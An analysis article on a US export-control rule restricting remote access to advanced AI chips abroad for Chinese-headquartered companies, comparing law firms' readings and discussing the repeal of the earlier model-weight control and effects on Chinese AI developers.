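Section 744.24 controls only chips outside the United States, and access to a model does not in itself require a licence under the rule. If OpenAI answers a Chinese-owned customer's requests from servers in Texas, the rule does not apply because nobody has exported those servers. National Law Review draws the same conclusion about rented chips, so under the rule's terms a Chinese developer could still rent 1,000 H100s in Texas.

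The position is less clear if the model runs abroad. BIS restricts computing power provided "to or for" covered companies, and it interprets "for" broadly in the preamble, the official explanation published with the rule. According to Holland & Knight, this includes renting computing power to a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a covered company, helps to train them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) An American AI company that rents servers in Singapore and sells Alibaba's unit there access to its models seems to fit the last description.

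Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule as requiring a licence when remote access "is being used to train or supply models" for covered companies. WilmerHale also thinks the rule covers permitted customers that provide models to those companies. A summary by National Law Review (2026) says only that access through an intermediary counts. These readings are compatible, but "providing" a model could mean handing over its weights or answering requests through an API. The broader meaning, which includes API access, is closer to industry usage, since companies that sell such access commonly call themselves model providers, but BIS would have to confirm it.

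| Arrangement | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| It rents 500 H100s there | No, but the older rule applies if that is over half of the data centre's computing power |
| It rents 1,000 H100s in Texas | No |
| An American company runs a model in Texas and sells access to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore | No |
| The American company runs the model in Singapore for the same customer | Possibly, if the computing power it provides exceeds the limit |

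The last case also depends on how BIS counts access. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive. If this means their share of the computing work, Chinese-owned customers would have to keep the equivalent of 758 H100s busy to reach the limit, which is about 2,400 long conversations at once in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model. If it means every chip that might handle their requests, one Chinese-owned customer could put a large data centre over the limit.

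An American AI company can avoid the question by running its models for these customers in the United States. The rule might therefore change where OpenAI runs its models for Alibaba's Singapore unit without stopping the sale.

The law firms disagree more clearly about whose use the rule covers. Jones Day includes companies merely located in China and companies owned or controlled by people there. The others say coverage depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a German carmaker's Shanghai office would not be covered. The licence requirement probably uses the headquarters test. Jones Day's wider description resembles the questions sellers must ask about ownership and control, which Holland & Knight thinks may stretch the meaning of "parent".

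BIS's power to make the rule is also in doubt. The rule departs from BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing, and WilmerHale says BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which is still not law, apparently assuming that it needed new powers. BIS has a somewhat better argument than it had in June, when it had to treat use of a model as an export. The new rule regulates chips and changes in their use, and a chip in Malaysia either left the United States or was made abroad under American export rules.

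### The end of the control on model weights

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. The rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and could extend to some weights produced abroad.

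The control on weights also affected cloud companies. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025) explains that a provider could be liable for helping a customer break the rules, and in some cases should ask whether the customer planned to export the model it was training. Officials had already recognized that a customer could train a model on rented chips and take the finished model elsewhere.

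Companies had until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the earlier rule. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to the November rule, the earlier one "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

No American export control now applies specifically to model weights. The general controls on dangerous uses and named organisations remain, and they probably cover closed weights, which are not published. Anthropic would probably still need a licence to send Claude's weights to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. It is less clear whether Anthropic would need one for a Chinese company that is on no list and has no known military or weapons work, though BIS could send Anthropic another letter requiring a licence.

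American developers keep these weights private because they are so valuable, and a licence requirement would not stop someone from stealing them. Repeal matters more for data centres abroad, because the old control would have limited where American companies could send copies of some models.

### Longer waits for Chinese models

Anonymous sources forecast that losing all overseas computing would stretch Moonshot's release interval from six months to a year or more. The company has a stake in that forecast, since a gloomy outlook might help it raise money for chips or argue against the controls. But the forecast is consistent with the size of the limit, which leaves far too little computing power to pre-train a flagship model.

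Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would increase China's lag by less than double. Suppose each new Moonshot model trails the best American one by four months on its release date, and American models improve steadily. With six months between releases, Moonshot's newest model is on average three months old, so the average lag is seven months. With a year between releases, the average lag is ten months. Buyers could also switch to a newer model from DeepSeek or Alibaba between Moonshot's releases, though this would help less if the rule slowed those developers too.

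Moonshot may keep some of its rented computing power, because BIS reviews applications case by case and Chinese developers can still rent small amounts abroad. SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry, expects Chinese laboratories to train more models in China and run them for customers overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would make some sense, because answering customers' requests is easier to divide between small, unconnected sites than training is. Training in China would use domestic chips, which are scarce, or smuggled ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If that is right, the loss of rented chips will hurt less than the official figures for chip sales would suggest.

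The rule affected the data centre business sooner. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This is one company's count, and a delayed contract may still go ahead with a licence or a different customer.

### Objections from companies and governments

Companies that thought they were following the law have the strongest complaint. BIS claims that its test for a data centre's main user has applied since 2023, and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. National Law Review describes this as making the ban retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres contestable. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, reports that Nvidia instructed that 51% of a data centre's business be non-Chinese. A data centre that followed this instruction would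 pass the older test but could easily exceed the new limit. One with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,900 to Chinese companies would be providing more than six times the permitted amount.

Law firms also object to the paperwork and to how low the limit is. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. These firms advise the companies that would have to comply, so their criticism is partly advocacy, but a small server maker may struggle to learn who owns the customers of a data centre in Thailand.

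The five newly restricted countries also have grounds for complaint. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for Malaysian hospitals now needs a licence, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia may not. The US Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations if the five governments tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia was already moving towards closer supervision, and in November its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

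Beijing had already criticised guidance that BIS issued on 31 May. The guidance confirmed that limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies also apply to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction. The November rule goes further by also restricting companies that never take possession of a chip.

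### Which kind of access Washington restricts more

By the end of November, a Chinese company needed American permission to rent a large number of chips in Malaysia, but no standing American rule required it to get permission to buy access to GPT through Singapore. The stricter treatment of chip rental makes sense if officials care most about what a buyer keeps, because a company that rents chips can use them to train its own frontier model, while most customers of a hosted model keep the work the model has done for them.

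BIS (2026) didn't present the rule as a judgement between the two. Its announcement said that the rule brought remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule, so it may not express one settled view. The shipping controls have also loosened in places. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China to case-by-case review, the standard BIS now applies to rental.

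There are also practical reasons to start with chips. Officials can count them and trace their owners, and export law has covered goods for decades. Limiting hosted models would require measuring how much an answer helps a buyer, and would cost American companies sales the administration wants them to make. The November restrictions on rented chips addressed what a developer could build and keep, while those imposed on Fable and Mythos in June addressed what an intelligence service might do with the models in a few weeks.
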